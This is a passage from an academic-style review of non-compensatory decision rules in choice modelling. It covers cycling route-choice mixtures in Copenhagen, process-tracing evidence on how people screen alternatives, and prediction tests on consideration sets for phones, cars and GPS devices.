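where π is the share of choices that follow the logit. The analyst estimates π together with the parameters of both classes. By Bayes' rule, if π is 0.726 and someone takes a route that has a probability of 0.02 in the logit and 0.30 in the disjunctive model, the choice is disjunctive with probability 0.85.

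The main data are GPS tracks of bicycle trips in Greater Copenhagen between September 2019 and May 2021. *Bikeability and the induced demand for cycling* (Fosgerau, Łukawska and colleagues, 2022) had used them to study how cycle lanes affect the amount of cycling. Cazor and colleagues took one trip from each of 4355 cyclists. They described routes by length, steep climbing, distance without cycle lanes or paths, distance on surfaces other than asphalt, and distance ridden against the traffic.

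GPS records the route a cyclist took but not the ones they rejected, so Cazor and colleagues used a computer to generate the alternatives. It varied the lengths of all the streets at random 10,000 times and found the shortest path each time. Removing routes with small, pointless detours left an average of 428 routes per trip. The disjunctive class depends heavily on this step, because the shortest computed route may not be the shortest route the cyclist knew. Cazor and colleagues make a similar objection to regret models, which also compare each alternative with the rest of the set.

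To check for overfitting, they estimated each model on a random half of the trips, calculated its log-likelihood on the other half, and repeated this procedure ten times.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood, all trips | Average log-likelihood, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive (generalised) | 8 | −14,127 | −7109 |
| Two disjunctive classes | 13 | −13,907 | −7004 |
| Logit | 6 | −12,666 | −6359 |
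| Two logit classes | 12 | −11,903 | −6001 |
| Logit and disjunctive | 15 | −11,514 | −5769 |

The disjunctive model does much worse than the logit when each is applied to all the trips. A mixture of the two beats a mixture of two logits by 389 points with three more parameters, and it did best in all ten held-out tests. Even the deterministic version, which adds only the share π to the logit, improves the log-likelihood by 693.

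Such gains generally call for caution. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) used trips by 400 travellers and vaccine choices by 2147 people to show that latent classes and randomly varying tastes improve fit but don't help to forecast new people's choices. Much of the improvement comes from treating each person's choices as a sequence, and a new person has no earlier choices to learn from. This problem doesn't affect the Copenhagen result, because the estimation there treats every trip separately and the cyclists in the held-out half are new to the model. But both halves come from the same streets, so the test provides little evidence about how well the model would forecast after a change to the city's cycle network.

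In the mixture, the disjunctive class accounts for 27.4 per cent of the trips. Its exponent is largest for length (0.28), followed by missing cycle lanes (0.15) and riding against the traffic (0.12), and climbing drops out. In this class, a route ten metres longer than the shortest is less than a tenth as likely to seem the shortest. The class therefore mainly describes people who take the shortest route, or one within a few metres of it, whatever it is like to ride on.

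Cazor and colleagues also fitted the models to public transport trips from the Danish travel survey, and the mixture again did best in every held-out test.

| | Work trips (2553) | Leisure trips (2257) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, logit | −3007 | −3346 |
| Log-likelihood, two logit classes | −2620 | −3032 |
| Log-likelihood, logit and disjunctive | −2544 | −2957 |
| Share of disjunctive class | 6.2% | 11.1% |

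They attribute the different shares to the difficulty of the task. Cyclists have far more possible routes than train and bus passengers, and commuters know their options better than people on leisure trips. This explanation fits the argument from limited mental capacity, but it rests on three samples that differ in many other ways, including how the researchers recorded the trips and which attributes they used.

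### Unusual tastes or a different rule

A cyclist who always takes the shortest route may be following a disjunctive rule, or may weigh every attribute and dislike extra distance very much. Researchers who mixed decision rules earlier also had difficulty telling such explanations apart. In *Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models*, Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly (2011) combined a logit with lexicographic rules, elimination by aspects, regret minimisation and several reference points. Each combination fitted much better than a logit alone.

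One data set used by Hess and colleagues has 1676 Danish drivers who each chose eight times between two car trips that differed only in time and cost. About 14 per cent of the drivers always took the cheaper trip and 6 per cent always the faster one, as people with a lexicographic rule would, and a model with two lexicographic classes gives those classes the same shares. When they let the weights on time and cost vary continuously from driver to driver, the shares fell to 6.9 and 2.6 per cent, because a utility-maximising driver who cares enough about money also takes the cheaper trip every time.

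In another data set, 996 rail travellers chose between tickets that differed in travel time, fare, seat reservation, wifi and flexibility. Hess and colleagues tried four versions of elimination by aspects. The most successful version keeps only the best alternatives on each attribute it considers, and its class made up 28.7 per cent of the travellers. When the model allowed tastes to vary, that share fell to 11.9 per cent, and the other three versions no longer improved on the model without them.

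Ignoring differences in decision rules can also exaggerate differences in taste. The model with varying tastes but no lexicographic classes had to give some drivers extreme weights. Adding the two small lexicographic classes cut the estimated standard deviation of the value of time from 268 to 126 kroner an hour.

Hancock and Hess (2021), in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, explain how a model can assign people to a decision rule that nobody uses. Suppose everyone maximises utility, but some people care much more about cost than others, and the analyst fits a model with one class of utility maximisers and one class that follows another rule. The model can represent two levels of cost sensitivity only by putting people into both classes. This improves the fit, but the improvement comes from the second set of weights, not from the second rule.

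They demonstrated the problem with 11 simulated data sets of 5000 choices each. In one, some simulated people maximised utility and others followed a strict form of regret minimisation, with two sets of tastes for each rule. The best-fitting two-class model had a milder form of regret minimisation in both classes, although none of the simulated people used that rule.

As a check, Hancock and Hess propose *model averaging*. The analyst first estimates each model separately on the whole sample, then fixes its parameters and estimates only each model's weight. Because the parameters cannot adjust to fit a subgroup, a second rule receives weight only if it explains some people's choices better with the parameters estimated on the whole sample. In simulations where people differed only in their tastes, averaging gave most of the weight to the rule that had generated the data.

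In a survey of 368 British commuters, a latent class model in which people could ignore attributes improved the log-likelihood by 308 and implied that more than half of them ignored every attribute except the fare. With averaging, the improvement was less than 4, and there was no sign that anyone ignored travel time, fare, crowding or the rate of delays. In a second survey, on commuting and salaries, averaging showed differences in both tastes and rules. Hancock and Hess concede that averaging can miss real differences in rules that appear only when the weights can adapt to a subgroup.

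Cazor and colleagues tested the objection in other ways. They first pointed to the mixture's advantage over two logits. They then kept the disjunctive class and added logit classes, each with its own tastes, until the Bayesian information criterion stopped improving at eight logit classes. The disjunctive share fell from 27 to about 13 per cent, with most of the fall in the first five classes. They also let each additional kilometre matter less on longer routes. This change improved a single logit by 332 points, far less than adding a disjunctive class did, and the disjunctive share in the mixture was still 24 per cent.

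These tests succeed only in part. Cazor and colleagues acknowledge that about half of the trips the two-class model classifies as disjunctive may reflect unusual tastes, so 13 per cent is a better estimate of the disjunctive share than 27. The true share could be lower, because they ran the two tests separately and didn't let tastes vary continuously, which is what shrank the rule classes for Hess and colleagues. It could also be higher, because some of the additional logit classes had weights implying that cyclists like climbing or the absence of cycle lanes, and these classes may be approximating a non-compensatory rule. The test that halved the cycling share has not been applied to the public transport shares.

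One of their examples suggests another reason for the good fit. A cyclist rode 8.53 km when a route of 8.27 km was available. The longer route had 3.33 km without cycle lanes, compared with 0.78 km on the shorter one, and 600 metres against the traffic, compared with 120. Both routes had the same amount of climbing and no unpaved stretches. Cazor and colleagues conclude that the cyclist cared only about avoiding unpaved surfaces, but that doesn't explain the choice, because the shorter route avoided them too. The cyclist may have made a stop on the way, for example.

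The disjunctive class can fit this trip because the route ties for best on surface and its faults elsewhere don't count against it. In the single logit, the route has a probability of less than one in a billion, so this one trip lowers the log-likelihood by more than 20 points. A modest number of such trips could account for much of the mixture's advantage. Held-out data would contain them too, so the cross-validation doesn't rule this out.

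Repeated trips by the same cyclists would help, because a person with a fixed rule should keep to the shortest route even where a slightly longer one is much more pleasant. However, the sample has only one trip per cyclist. The problem is still open. *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity* (2025) lists different decision rules among several reasons why people's choices differ, and describes separating these reasons as challenging.

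### Rates of substitution and welfare

Transport planners use route choice models largely to find out what an improvement is worth to travellers. In the logit class of the cycling mixture, the answer is a constant. Cyclists would ride 181 metres further to avoid a kilometre without cycle lanes, whichever route they are on. In the deterministic disjunctive model, the marginal rate of substitution is either zero or infinite. In the generalised model it is

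(d1 × s1 × q1) / (d2 × s2 × q2)

for attributes 1 and 2, so it depends on how likely the route is to seem best on each of them, and therefore on all the other routes.

With the Copenhagen estimates, these rates vary enormously. For a route with a 1 per cent chance of seeming best on cycle lanes and an even chance of seeming the shortest, the formula implies that users would ride less than half a metre further to avoid a kilometre without cycle lanes. If the same route is 58 metres longer than the shortest, it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of seeming the shortest, and the figure rises to about 180 kilometres. Neither figure is a sensible basis for valuing a cycle lane, because the first applies to someone who cares only about length and the second to a route so unlikely to seem the shortest that further distance hardly matters.

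Cazor and colleagues therefore calculate a rate for each trip, averaging over the two classes, weighted by the probability that the trip belongs to each, and report the median. The mean would be useless because some rates are practically infinite. For work trips by public transport, the medians are mostly within 20% of the logit's rates. The largest exception is time on local trains, whose value relative to walking time to the station falls from 0.52 to 0.29. But the median is a poor guide to travellers in a minority class, whose choices may not respond to a small improvement.

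The usual measure of total benefit fails more seriously. In a logit, planners compare the expected utility of the available alternatives before and after a project. This is the *log-sum*, the logarithm of the sum of exp(V), and it can only rise when an alternative improves. The equivalent for the disjunctive model is the logarithm of the sum of the scores. The fast trip, the cheap trip and the compromise have deterministic scores of 1, 1 and 0, so the log-sum is ln 2, or 0.69. If a new line cuts the compromise's time and cost from 1.2 to 0.9, the compromise becomes the best on both, the scores become 0, 0 and 1, and the log-sum falls to zero. Everyone can now make a faster and cheaper trip, but the measure falls because it depends on how many alternatives are best at something, not on how good they are. Cazor and colleagues advise against using it to measure welfare.

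Hess and colleagues identify a further problem with threshold rules. The estimated benefit of a change can depend on the order in which changes are made. Suppose a cycle route is 80 metres longer than the shortest one, and the city builds two shortcuts that save 50 metres each. The first attracts almost nobody from the disjunctive class, because the route is still 30 metres too long, and the second makes it the shortest. An analyst who assesses the projects one at a time would credit nearly all the benefit to whichever shortcut the city builds last.

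## Evidence from observing how people decide

Several decision rules can lead to the same choice, so choices alone may not show which rule a person used. Since the 1970s, psychologists have also recorded what people do while deciding. An *information board* hides each attribute level on a card or behind a box on a screen, so the researcher can see which items a person opens and in what order. Mouselab is a widely used computer version. Eye trackers record where people look, and in what order, when all the information is visible. Researchers also collect verbal protocols, either while people decide or afterwards from memory.

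Each rule should produce a different pattern of reading. Suppose the tenant with three cutoffs reads each flat's rent, then its commute, then its size, and moves on to the next flat once the remaining items could not change the result under the rule. The table gives the number of items the tenant reads.

| Rule | P | Q | R | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
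| Two of three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Disjunctive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A weighted sum requires every item about every flat, so when a person reads more about some flats than others, researchers usually take it as a sign that the person is not using one. But uneven reading does not identify which rule the person is using. The conjunctive and disjunctive tenants both read seven items, but the conjunctive tenant reads most about P, the only flat that passes, while the disjunctive tenant reads most about S, the only flat that fails.

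### More apartments, more elimination

In 1976, John Payne combined an information board with verbal protocols to study how people choose between apartments. He varied the number of apartments and attributes. With two apartments, people searched as a weighted sum requires. With more apartments, they tried to eliminate some quickly, after looking at little information about each.

Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, reviewed this experiment together with later ones. In the apartment study, 17 of the 18 participants shifted towards elimination, but only 14 of the 25 did so in a 1978 study by Payne and Myron Braunstein, who used gambles. Payne concludes that people use compensatory rules when choosing between two alternatives, and appear to use elimination by aspects or a conjunctive rule when choosing among several. Because the same people changed their behaviour with the number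 of alternatives, it makes little sense to ask whether a person uses compensatory rules in general.

The number of attributes had much less effect. Neither Payne in 1976 nor Richard Olshavsky in 1979 found any sign that more attributes changed the rule, although Olshavsky's participants read the attributes more selectively when there were more of them. This only partly fits the argument from limited capacity, because people might be expected to abandon a weighted sum as extra attributes make it more laborious. They seem to have saved effort by ignoring some attributes instead, which still allows trade-offs among the rest.

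Payne's evidence on the three rules is limited. Under both conjunctive screening and elimination by aspects, people drop an apartment at its first failure, so the search traces look alike. A disjunctive rule would also lead people to examine some apartments more fully than others, but Payne's participants were looking for reasons to reject apartments, which is evidence against that rule.

### Reading by attribute or by alternative

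Researchers often summarise the order of search with the *Payne index*. They count the moves between attributes of the same alternative, subtract the moves between alternatives on the same attribute, and divide by the total of the two. The index is 1 for someone who reads one alternative at a time and −1 for someone who reads one attribute at a time. Researchers usually interpret reading by alternative as a sign of compensatory rules and reading by attribute as a sign of non-compensatory ones.

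The same decision rule can give different index values, depending on the order in which a person reads the information. If the conjunctive tenant reads flat by flat, the seven items give an index of 0.5. If the tenant reads all four rents first, then the commutes of P and R, and finally the size of P, the same seven items give −1.

The index also depends on how many flats and attributes are on the board. With eight attributes and two flats, each box shares its flat with seven others and its attribute with one, so someone who opens boxes at random scores about 6/8, or 0.75. With twelve flats, each box still shares its flat with seven others but shares its attribute with eleven, and the random score is −4/18, or −0.22. Search therefore looks more attribute-based when there are more flats, even if people open boxes at random. Payne reports some evidence that search becomes more attribute-based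 as alternatives are added, but calls this effect weaker than the shift to elimination.

The recording method can affect how people search, because opening a box takes more effort than moving one's eyes. *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* (Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast, 2008) describes two comparisons. In 1977, W. Fred van Raaij tracked the eyes of 20 housewives as they chose among 13 brands of coffee, and had them choose again with an information board four months later. They looked at more than half of the information with the eye tracker and about a third with the board. In 1996, by contrast, Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson found that people choosing apartments and gambles saw a smaller share of the information with an eye tracker than with Mouselab, though they were faster and looked at items again more often. Lohse and Johnson also found more reading by attribute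 with the eye tracker, so Mouselab may make people look more compensatory than they are.

The way information is presented also affects how people decide. According to Payne, James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar found in 1977 that people acquire information in whatever order the display encourages. In 1980, Oswald Huber found that numerical information leads people to compare alternatives directly with each other on an attribute, and less often with a criterion such as a cutoff. Someone who reads "950 euros" and "1050 euros" side by side can easily see the difference, while someone who reads "expensive" can do little except judge whether the option is too expensive.

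Early studies with information boards suggested that people first read across alternatives on one attribute and later read about one alternative at a time, as a two-stage model implies. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review, reports that eye tracking at first confirmed this order. Later data showed that people switch back and forth between the two kinds of reading. They might switch because they screen, weigh and then screen again, or because they are checking a figure or comparing two finalists.

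### Time pressure

Peter Wright suggested in 1974 that people simplify a decision under time pressure by giving more weight to negative information, and found support for this. In 1981, Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz had people choose between gambles and recorded what they looked at. Under high time pressure, people spent more of their time on the amount they could lose and the probability of losing it, and chose less risky gambles. This is consistent with a conjunctive rule, under which a person looks for features that fail a cutoff, whereas a disjunctive rule would direct attention to the best features. But people who put more weight on losses in a weighted sum would behave the same way, and Payne judged in 1982 that the studies did not yet show whether time pressure changes the rule.

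Alongside the simulations described earlier, Payne and colleagues ran experiments on the same question. People chose between gambles on a Mouselab-type display, with or without a time limit. With a 25-second limit, they mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With a 15-second limit, they also moved towards reading by attribute. One would expect this order if people give up weighing only when speeding up is not enough. However, the gambles had no natural cutoffs, and a lexicographic rule also requires reading by attribute.

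### Students who turned their rules into instructions

Reisen and colleagues asked people directly how they combine what they have read, which search records do not show, and checked the answers. In their first experiment, 37 engineering and science students in Lausanne named the phone attributes they cared about and then made 30 choices, each among four real phones with the brand hidden. Each student then worked with the experimenter to turn their decision rule into instructions precise enough for someone else to follow. A student who wanted to drop phones that were "too expensive", for example, had to give a price. The students saw the screens from five of their choices to help them remember. They earned one franc for each of the 30 choices that their instructions reproduced.

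Of the 31 students with usable instructions, 30 eliminated phones in some way, 23 added up attribute values, and 22 did both. One student's instructions were to drop phones without text messaging and phones with a standby time under 300 hours, and then to choose the phone with the highest weighted score on three features. That is a conjunctive screen followed by utility maximisation. About a third of the students eliminated phones by comparing them with the others on offer, dropping a phone if it was noticeably worse than the best one on an attribute.

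| Rule used to predict the student's choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The student's own instructions | 73% |
| Other students' instructions | 34% |
| Weighted or unweighted sums, six versions | 55–57% |
| Lexicographic rules, five versions | 47–51% |
| Best of these eleven versions for each student | 66% |
| Random choice | 25% |

The figure for other students' instructions shows that the rules were personal and that no phone was so much better than the others that any sensible rule would have predicted the choice. The comparison with the standard rules is less fair, because the students supplied their own cutoffs and weights, while the standard rules used only the students' ranking of the attributes. The students also wrote their instructions after making the choices that the instructions were meant to predict.

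In a second experiment with 27 students, the instructions predicted 67 per cent of the choices. The students saw half of the choice sets twice and chose the same option both times in only 73 per cent of cases. Suppose each student had one rule and departed from it at random, equally often on both occasions. To produce 73 per cent agreement, students would have to follow their rules about 85 per cent of the time, since 0.85 squared is 0.72. A perfect description of the rules would then have predicted about 85 per cent of the choices, so inconsistency explains only some of the errors.

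The search records from the first experiment only partly support the students' accounts. After correction for the shape of the board, 22 of the 31 students read mainly by attribute and five mainly by alternative. But in two thirds of the trials, students opened further information about a phone that their own rule had already eliminated, although someone who has eliminated a phone has no reason to look at it again. Reisen and colleagues suggest that people may first look around to get an overview before settling on a rule or its cutoffs. The conjunctive rule is attractive in theory because it reduces reading, but if they are right, it reduces reading by less in practice.

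### Sorting a hundred cars

The students in the phone study had four options at a time, fewer than most shoppers have to screen. Dzyabura reports in-depth interviews with 38 car consumers, who each judged 100 real cars chosen to match what was on the market. Hauser and colleagues report that people sorted cards into cars they would consider, cars they would not and cars they were unsure about. They sorted the first 50 in silence and commented aloud on the other 50, then went back through the piles and explained their rules. Cameras filmed the cards and the person, and independent judges who did not know the researchers' hypotheses classified the rules.

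Most people decided quickly, and 89 per cent averaged under five seconds per car. The judges decided that 76 per cent used non-compensatory rules, typically conjunctive ones that required particular features. Some people had more than one list of requirements. One would consider a Toyota Yaris for its styling, interior room and low fuel consumption, but also liked "the idea of a kind of a hotrod", a type of car that usually has poor room and poor fuel economy. No single list of cutoffs accepts both cars, but a disjunction of two conjunctions does. This observation led the researchers to model such rules, though they note that the sample was too small to tell how common the rules are.

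The speed supports simple rules less strongly than it might seem. Students in the experiments by Payne and colleagues took 0.67 seconds per item, and at that rate a person could read about seven items in five seconds. That leaves little time to multiply each by a weight, but a person could still form a rough overall impression. The cars were also real, so many people already knew some of them and could recall an opinion formed long before, by whatever rule.

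The interviews are better evidence on the type of rule than on speed, because people explained why they put a car in one pile or another. Their explanations clearly distinguish conjunctive rules from disjunctions of conjunctions. The typical cases include neither a simple disjunctive rule, where one good feature is enough regardless of the others, nor a subset-conjunctive rule, where any t acceptable features are enough.

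### Writing the rule down for an agent

In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010) gave people a stronger reason to describe their rules accurately. They asked 143 students in Hong Kong to write an e-mail to a friend who would pick a mobile phone for them. One student in 30 would win a phone, which an agent following the student's instructions might choose. The winner would also receive cash to bring the prize up to 2500 Hong Kong dollars. The researchers told the students that the agents would be audited and paid only if they followed the instructions.

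Two judges coded the e-mails independently and then resolved their disagreements. Of the students, 78.3 per cent mixed compensatory and non-compensatory instructions, 21.0 per cent gave only compensatory ones, and one student gave only non-compensatory ones. Students most often eliminated the lowest camera resolution (31.5 per cent) and the colour pink (29.4 per cent). The e-mails covered both screening and the final choice, so a student who first eliminated some options and then weighed the rest would count as mixed.

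The students also marked which of 32 phones they would consider, and did so again with new phones later in the session and three weeks afterwards. Ding and colleagues scored predictions of these sets on an information measure that is 0 per cent for random guessing and 100 per cent for perfect prediction. Predicting that people reject everything also scores zero, although it is right for about 71 per cent of the phones. In a second study, 204 American students did similar tasks for cars that varied across 20 brands and ten other features, for a chance to win 40,000 dollars towards a car.

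| Source of the prediction | Phones, same session | Phones, three weeks later | Cars, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail in the person's own words | 27.6% | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| Rules stated in a structured form | 19.5% | 19.7% | 7.8% |
| Additive model fitted to earlier answers | 25.3% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Additive model with capped weights | 19.3% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Lexicographic model | 24.5% | 23.0% | – |
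| Disjunctions of conjunctions | 23.2% | 22.4% | – |

For phones, the e-mails predicted about as well as the best fitted models. For cars, they predicted clearly better, since each person could judge only 30 cars, which gave the models too little data. To turn the e-mails into predictions, Ding and colleagues still needed to know how many products each person considers, which they took from the earlier answers.

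Eliminations alone scored 14.9 and 14.5 per cent in the two phone tests, about half as much as the full e-mails. Cutoffs therefore describe only part of how these people decided what to consider. The additive model, with weights capped so that no attribute could dominate, was also significantly worse than the best methods. The results fit a rule in which people set a few strict requirements and then apply their preferences to the options that meet them.

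People seem to state too many requirements when asked for them directly. In the car study, the structured form was Casemap, an established questionnaire in which people mark unacceptable attribute levels. Predictions from Casemap were significantly more likely than predictions from the e-mails to miss cars that people did consider. A researcher who relied on such a form would overestimate how much people use conjunctive rules.

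Practice also made a large difference. The car e-mails scored 16.1 per cent when people had already done another task and 8.4 per cent when they wrote the e-mail first. In the second case, the lead over the other methods was not statistically significant. People may have been learning to express their rules, or forming them as they went along. The phone students all wrote their e-mails after judging 64 phones, so their results don't show how well shoppers could describe their rules before looking at any products.

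The judges' coding involved interpretation. One student wanted a price of about 2000 dollars and no more, disliked pink phones and wanted a large screen. The judges coded pink phones and small screens as eliminated, but found the price too ambiguous to code. Another reader could easily have treated the price as a firm limit and the colour as a preference. The coding scheme also limits what can be learned from the study about the three rules, because it removes every product that has an eliminated level, which is a conjunctive rule by construction. It could not easily represent a disjunctive instruction, such as accepting any Nokia or any other phone with a very good camera, or a subset-conjunctive one, such as accepting a phone with any three of five features.

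### People who weigh the attributes

Among people who described their own decision rules, judges found that roughly a fifth of the students in the phone study and a quarter of the consumers in the car study did not use non-compensatory rules. Hauser and colleagues expect people to weigh features against each other more when there are few alternatives or features, when time pressure is low, and when they are making a final decision after an initial screening. The same shopper may therefore use cutoffs to shorten a long list and then weigh the last three products.

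Where people look when choosing from small sets is consistent with this. In *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, people chose between two complex visual objects whose attributes were in separate places. They looked at three or four of the informative attributes and mostly moved their gaze within one object before turning to the other. They did this both when an object's value depended on particular combinations of attributes and when each attribute counted separately.

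Arndt Bröder provided some of the best-known evidence against the general use of a non-compensatory rule. In four experiments published in 2000, with 210 participants in all, people used a list of cues to infer which alternative scored higher on some criterion. Bröder compared each person's answers with the predictions of *take-the-best*, a lexicographic rule that chooses the alternative favoured by the most important cue on which the alternatives differ. The first experiment ruled out the possibility that everyone used this rule. In the second, it fitted at most 28 per cent of the participants, and in the third 53 per cent. The fourth suggested that people switch to the rule when they have to pay for information.

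In later experiments, published in 2003, Bröder tested more directly whether people use simple rules because their mental capacity is limited. Participants whose working memory was occupied by a second task were no more likely to use the simple rule. Where the simple rule had the highest payoff, the people who used it tended to score higher on an intelligence test. These results are hard to reconcile with the limited-capacity argument. They fit better with people choosing a rule that suits the situation, which itself takes some ability. The effect of information costs also supports this explanation, since charging for each item makes reading more expensive without making the arithmetic harder.

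These experiments concern inferences with a right answer rather than preferences, and the participants had no standards of their own to apply. The results count against take-the-best, a non-compensatory rule that, unlike the three considered here, has no cutoffs. They do show that many people look at more information than a simple rule needs when there are two or three alternatives on the screen and information is free.

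### How far to trust what people say

Much of the evidence for cutoffs comes from people's own accounts. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no ability to observe their own higher mental processes, and so may report a plausible reason for a choice instead of the actual one. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1984 that reports can be informative if people give them during the task or immediately afterwards and the researcher asks for the thoughts they had. In 1989, J. Edward Russo, Eric Johnson and Debra Stephens found that people reporting afterwards left out steps they had taken and added steps they had not. They also argued that talking during a task can change how accurately people perform it.

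The size of the problem seems to vary with the task. John Carroll and Payne found no reliable difference in speed, decisions or information requested between people who thought aloud about parole decisions and people who decided silently. In a 1983 study described by Reisen and colleagues, David Larcker and V. Parker Lessig asked people which of 50 companies' shares they would consider buying and turned their accounts of how they decided into step-by-step models. These models reproduced 84.4 per cent of the judgements, compared with 73 per cent for a linear model, so the accounts do contain information about people's decisions.

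A rule that reproduces a person's decisions may not be the rule they used, because an additive score with suitable weights gives the same answers as a cutoff rule. Someone who rejects expensive phones because a high price carries a large penalty in their overall score could honestly describe this as a price limit, and the description would predict their choices well. Reisen and colleagues accept that some of their students may have had no fixed rule while choosing and made one up when asked. Their interviews also departed from Ericsson and Simon's conditions, because the students had to construct a precise rule instead of recalling their thoughts.

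Combining methods helps because a false account of a decision rule is unlikely to match both a person's choices and their information search. In the phone experiments, the students' accounts matched their choices fairly well but their search rather poorly.

### Traces of the disjunctive and counting rules

Process data favour the conjunctive rule over the disjunctive and subset-conjunctive rules, but partly because researchers have looked for eliminations. Reisen and colleagues checked whether students stopped reading about a phone once it had failed a requirement. The corresponding check for a disjunctive rule is whether people stop reading about a product once they have accepted it, and read longest about the products they reject.

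That check could provide unusually clear evidence. In the experiment with complex visual objects, people looked more at the object they chose than at the other one, even though there was nothing to screen out. Longer reading about accepted products is therefore weak evidence for a conjunctive rule, since people may look longer at what they like. That tendency would not easily explain longer reading about rejected products.

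Counting is harder to detect, because a person who requires any two acceptable attributes out of three reads almost the same amount about every flat, much as someone using a weighted sum would (see the table at the start of this section). The closest example is one of the phone students, who listed nine features, such as a radio, a speakerphone and e-mail, and chose the phone with the most of them. This student treated the features as interchangeable, as the subset-conjunctive rule does, but did not require a minimum number, such as five. The rule was therefore an unweighted sum, and Reisen and colleagues reasonably classified it as additive.

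## Evidence from predicting what people consider and choose

Search records and people's own accounts seldom single out one rule, so researchers also fit each rule to some of a person's answers and use it to predict others. Prediction is a fairer test than fit because a flexible rule can match the first answers by chance but then predict the new ones badly. An additive utility can reproduce a cutoff rule, so many researchers test both an unrestricted additive model and the q-compensatory model, which caps the weights.

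### Handheld GPS devices

The fullest comparison of the three rules appeared in 2010 and forms the first essay of Dzyabura's thesis. German members of a consumer panel saw 32 handheld GPS devices, described by 16 features with two levels each, such as a colour or monochrome screen and a battery life of 12 or 30 hours. They marked the devices they would consider. After some brain-teasers to clear their memory, they did the same for 32 new devices. To encourage careful answers, a lottery gave them a chance to win one of the devices they had marked. About 580 people gave usable answers across five versions of the task.

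Dzyabura fitted each rule to the first 32 answers with a Bayesian method and a machine-learning method. The Bayesian method assumes that people's weights or standards vary around those of the population, so each person's answers also inform the estimates for everyone else. The machine-learning method searches for the one rule that best reproduces a person's answers, with a penalty for complexity. For disjunctions of conjunctions, Dzyabura used two machine-learning methods, mathematical programming and logical analysis of data.

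The table shows how well the models predicted the answers about the new devices in the main version of the task. The hit rate is the share of devices that a model classified correctly. The information score is 0 per cent for random guessing and 100 per cent for perfect prediction.

| Rule | Bayesian: hit rate | Bayesian: information | Machine learning: hit rate | Machine learning: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
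| Conjunctive | 77.7% | 6.2% | 52.6% | 13.3% |
| Disjunctive | 66.7% | 17.8% | 77.5% | 8.1% |
| Subset-conjunctive, 4 of 16 | 75.4% | 24.7% | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| Additive, q-compensatory | 78.3% | 14.6% | 76.2% | 6.3% |
| Additive, unrestricted | 78.5% | 15.0% | 80.6% | 23.0% |
| Disjunction of conjunctions (mathematical programming) | – | – | 81.9% | 32.0% |
| Disjunction of conjunctions (logical analysis) | – | – | 82.2% | 34.6% |

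The thesis reports a hit rate of 73.4 per cent for the Bayesian q-compensatory model, but the improvement over chance listed beside it implies 78.3 per cent, the figure shown here.

People considered 7.2 of the new devices on average, so a model that predicts they will reject every device is right 77.5 per cent of the time. The best model classifies only about one and a half more devices per person correctly. A useful model can also have a lower hit rate than one that predicts rejection throughout. Suppose someone considers seven devices, and a model predicts seven and gets three of them right. It makes eight mistakes, one more than a model that predicts none, although it has identified nearly half of the devices the person considers. The information score gives credit for this, which is why the Bayesian subset-conjunctive model scores well on it despite a hit rate below 77.5 per cent.

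The two versions of the disjunction of conjunctions score highest on both measures. Their hit rates are 1.3 and 1.6 points higher than the machine-learning additive model's, or about half a device per person, and only the larger gap is statistically significant. Their information scores are 9 and 12 points higher, and both gaps are significant. One reason is that the additive model predicts consideration sets that are too small.

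The result held when Dzyabura changed the task. People considered 4.3 devices on average when they marked only the ones they would consider, 7.8 when they had to judge every device, and 10.6 when they marked only the ones they would reject. In these three formats, and in a fourth that showed the devices one at a time, both versions of the disjunction of conjunctions had significantly higher information scores than all ten other models. One of the two versions also had the best hit rate in every format, although in one format the machine-learning additive model's hit rate was not significantly different. Results were similar for American MBA students and for Germans who saw text instead of pictures, and the additive model again came closest.

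### Conjunctive, disjunctive and counting rules compared

The GPS results don't give a consistent ranking of the three basic rules. The conjunctive rule has the best hit rate and the worst information score of the three under the Bayesian method, but the worst hit rate and the best information score under machine learning. This reversal suggests that the scores don't mainly reflect how people decide.

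The winning model also differs from the basic rules less than its name suggests. For all but 7 per cent of people, the mathematical programming method fitted a single short list, which is a conjunctive rule that ignores the other features. The conjunctive benchmark could have represented the same rule by treating both levels of each ignored feature as acceptable. The four-of-sixteen rule could also have represented it, by treating some of the ignored features as always acceptable and the rest as never acceptable.

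So for most people, the benchmarks did worse because the estimation picked a poor rule from a much larger collection. Each of the 16 features can be required, forbidden or ignored, so 32 answers have to identify one of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, conjunctive rules. Limiting the rule to four conditions leaves about 34,000. When Dzyabura removed the penalties from the mathematical programming method, its hit rate fell from 81.9 to 75.7 per cent, a much larger change than the gap between the method and the additive model. In the format where people marked only the devices they would consider, nobody got a second list, and the method still had a higher information score than every benchmark. The GPS test therefore supports short conjunctive rules more than it supports disjunctions of conjunctions as a separate kind of rule.

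The experiment's design made it hard for a disjunctive rule to predict well. Each level of a feature appeared on half of the 32 devices, so anyone who finds even one level good enough by itself accepts at least 16. Participants considered about eight, which is the number a conjunctive rule with two requirements accepts. For a person who considers few devices, the disjunctive rule that makes the fewest mistakes is often one that accepts nothing. This may be why the machine-learning version has exactly the same hit rate as a model that rejects everything.

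The battery buyers, by contrast, accepted 82 per cent of their cards, and the conjunctive rule did far worse than the disjunctive and two-pass rules. Gilbride and Allenby's camera buyers, who could take at most one of six cameras, seemed to follow a conjunctive rule. These comparisons therefore partly measure how attractive the researchers made the products and how many of them people could keep. To compare the rules fairly, a researcher would need some products that are excellent on one feature and poor on the rest, and others that are adequate on everything.

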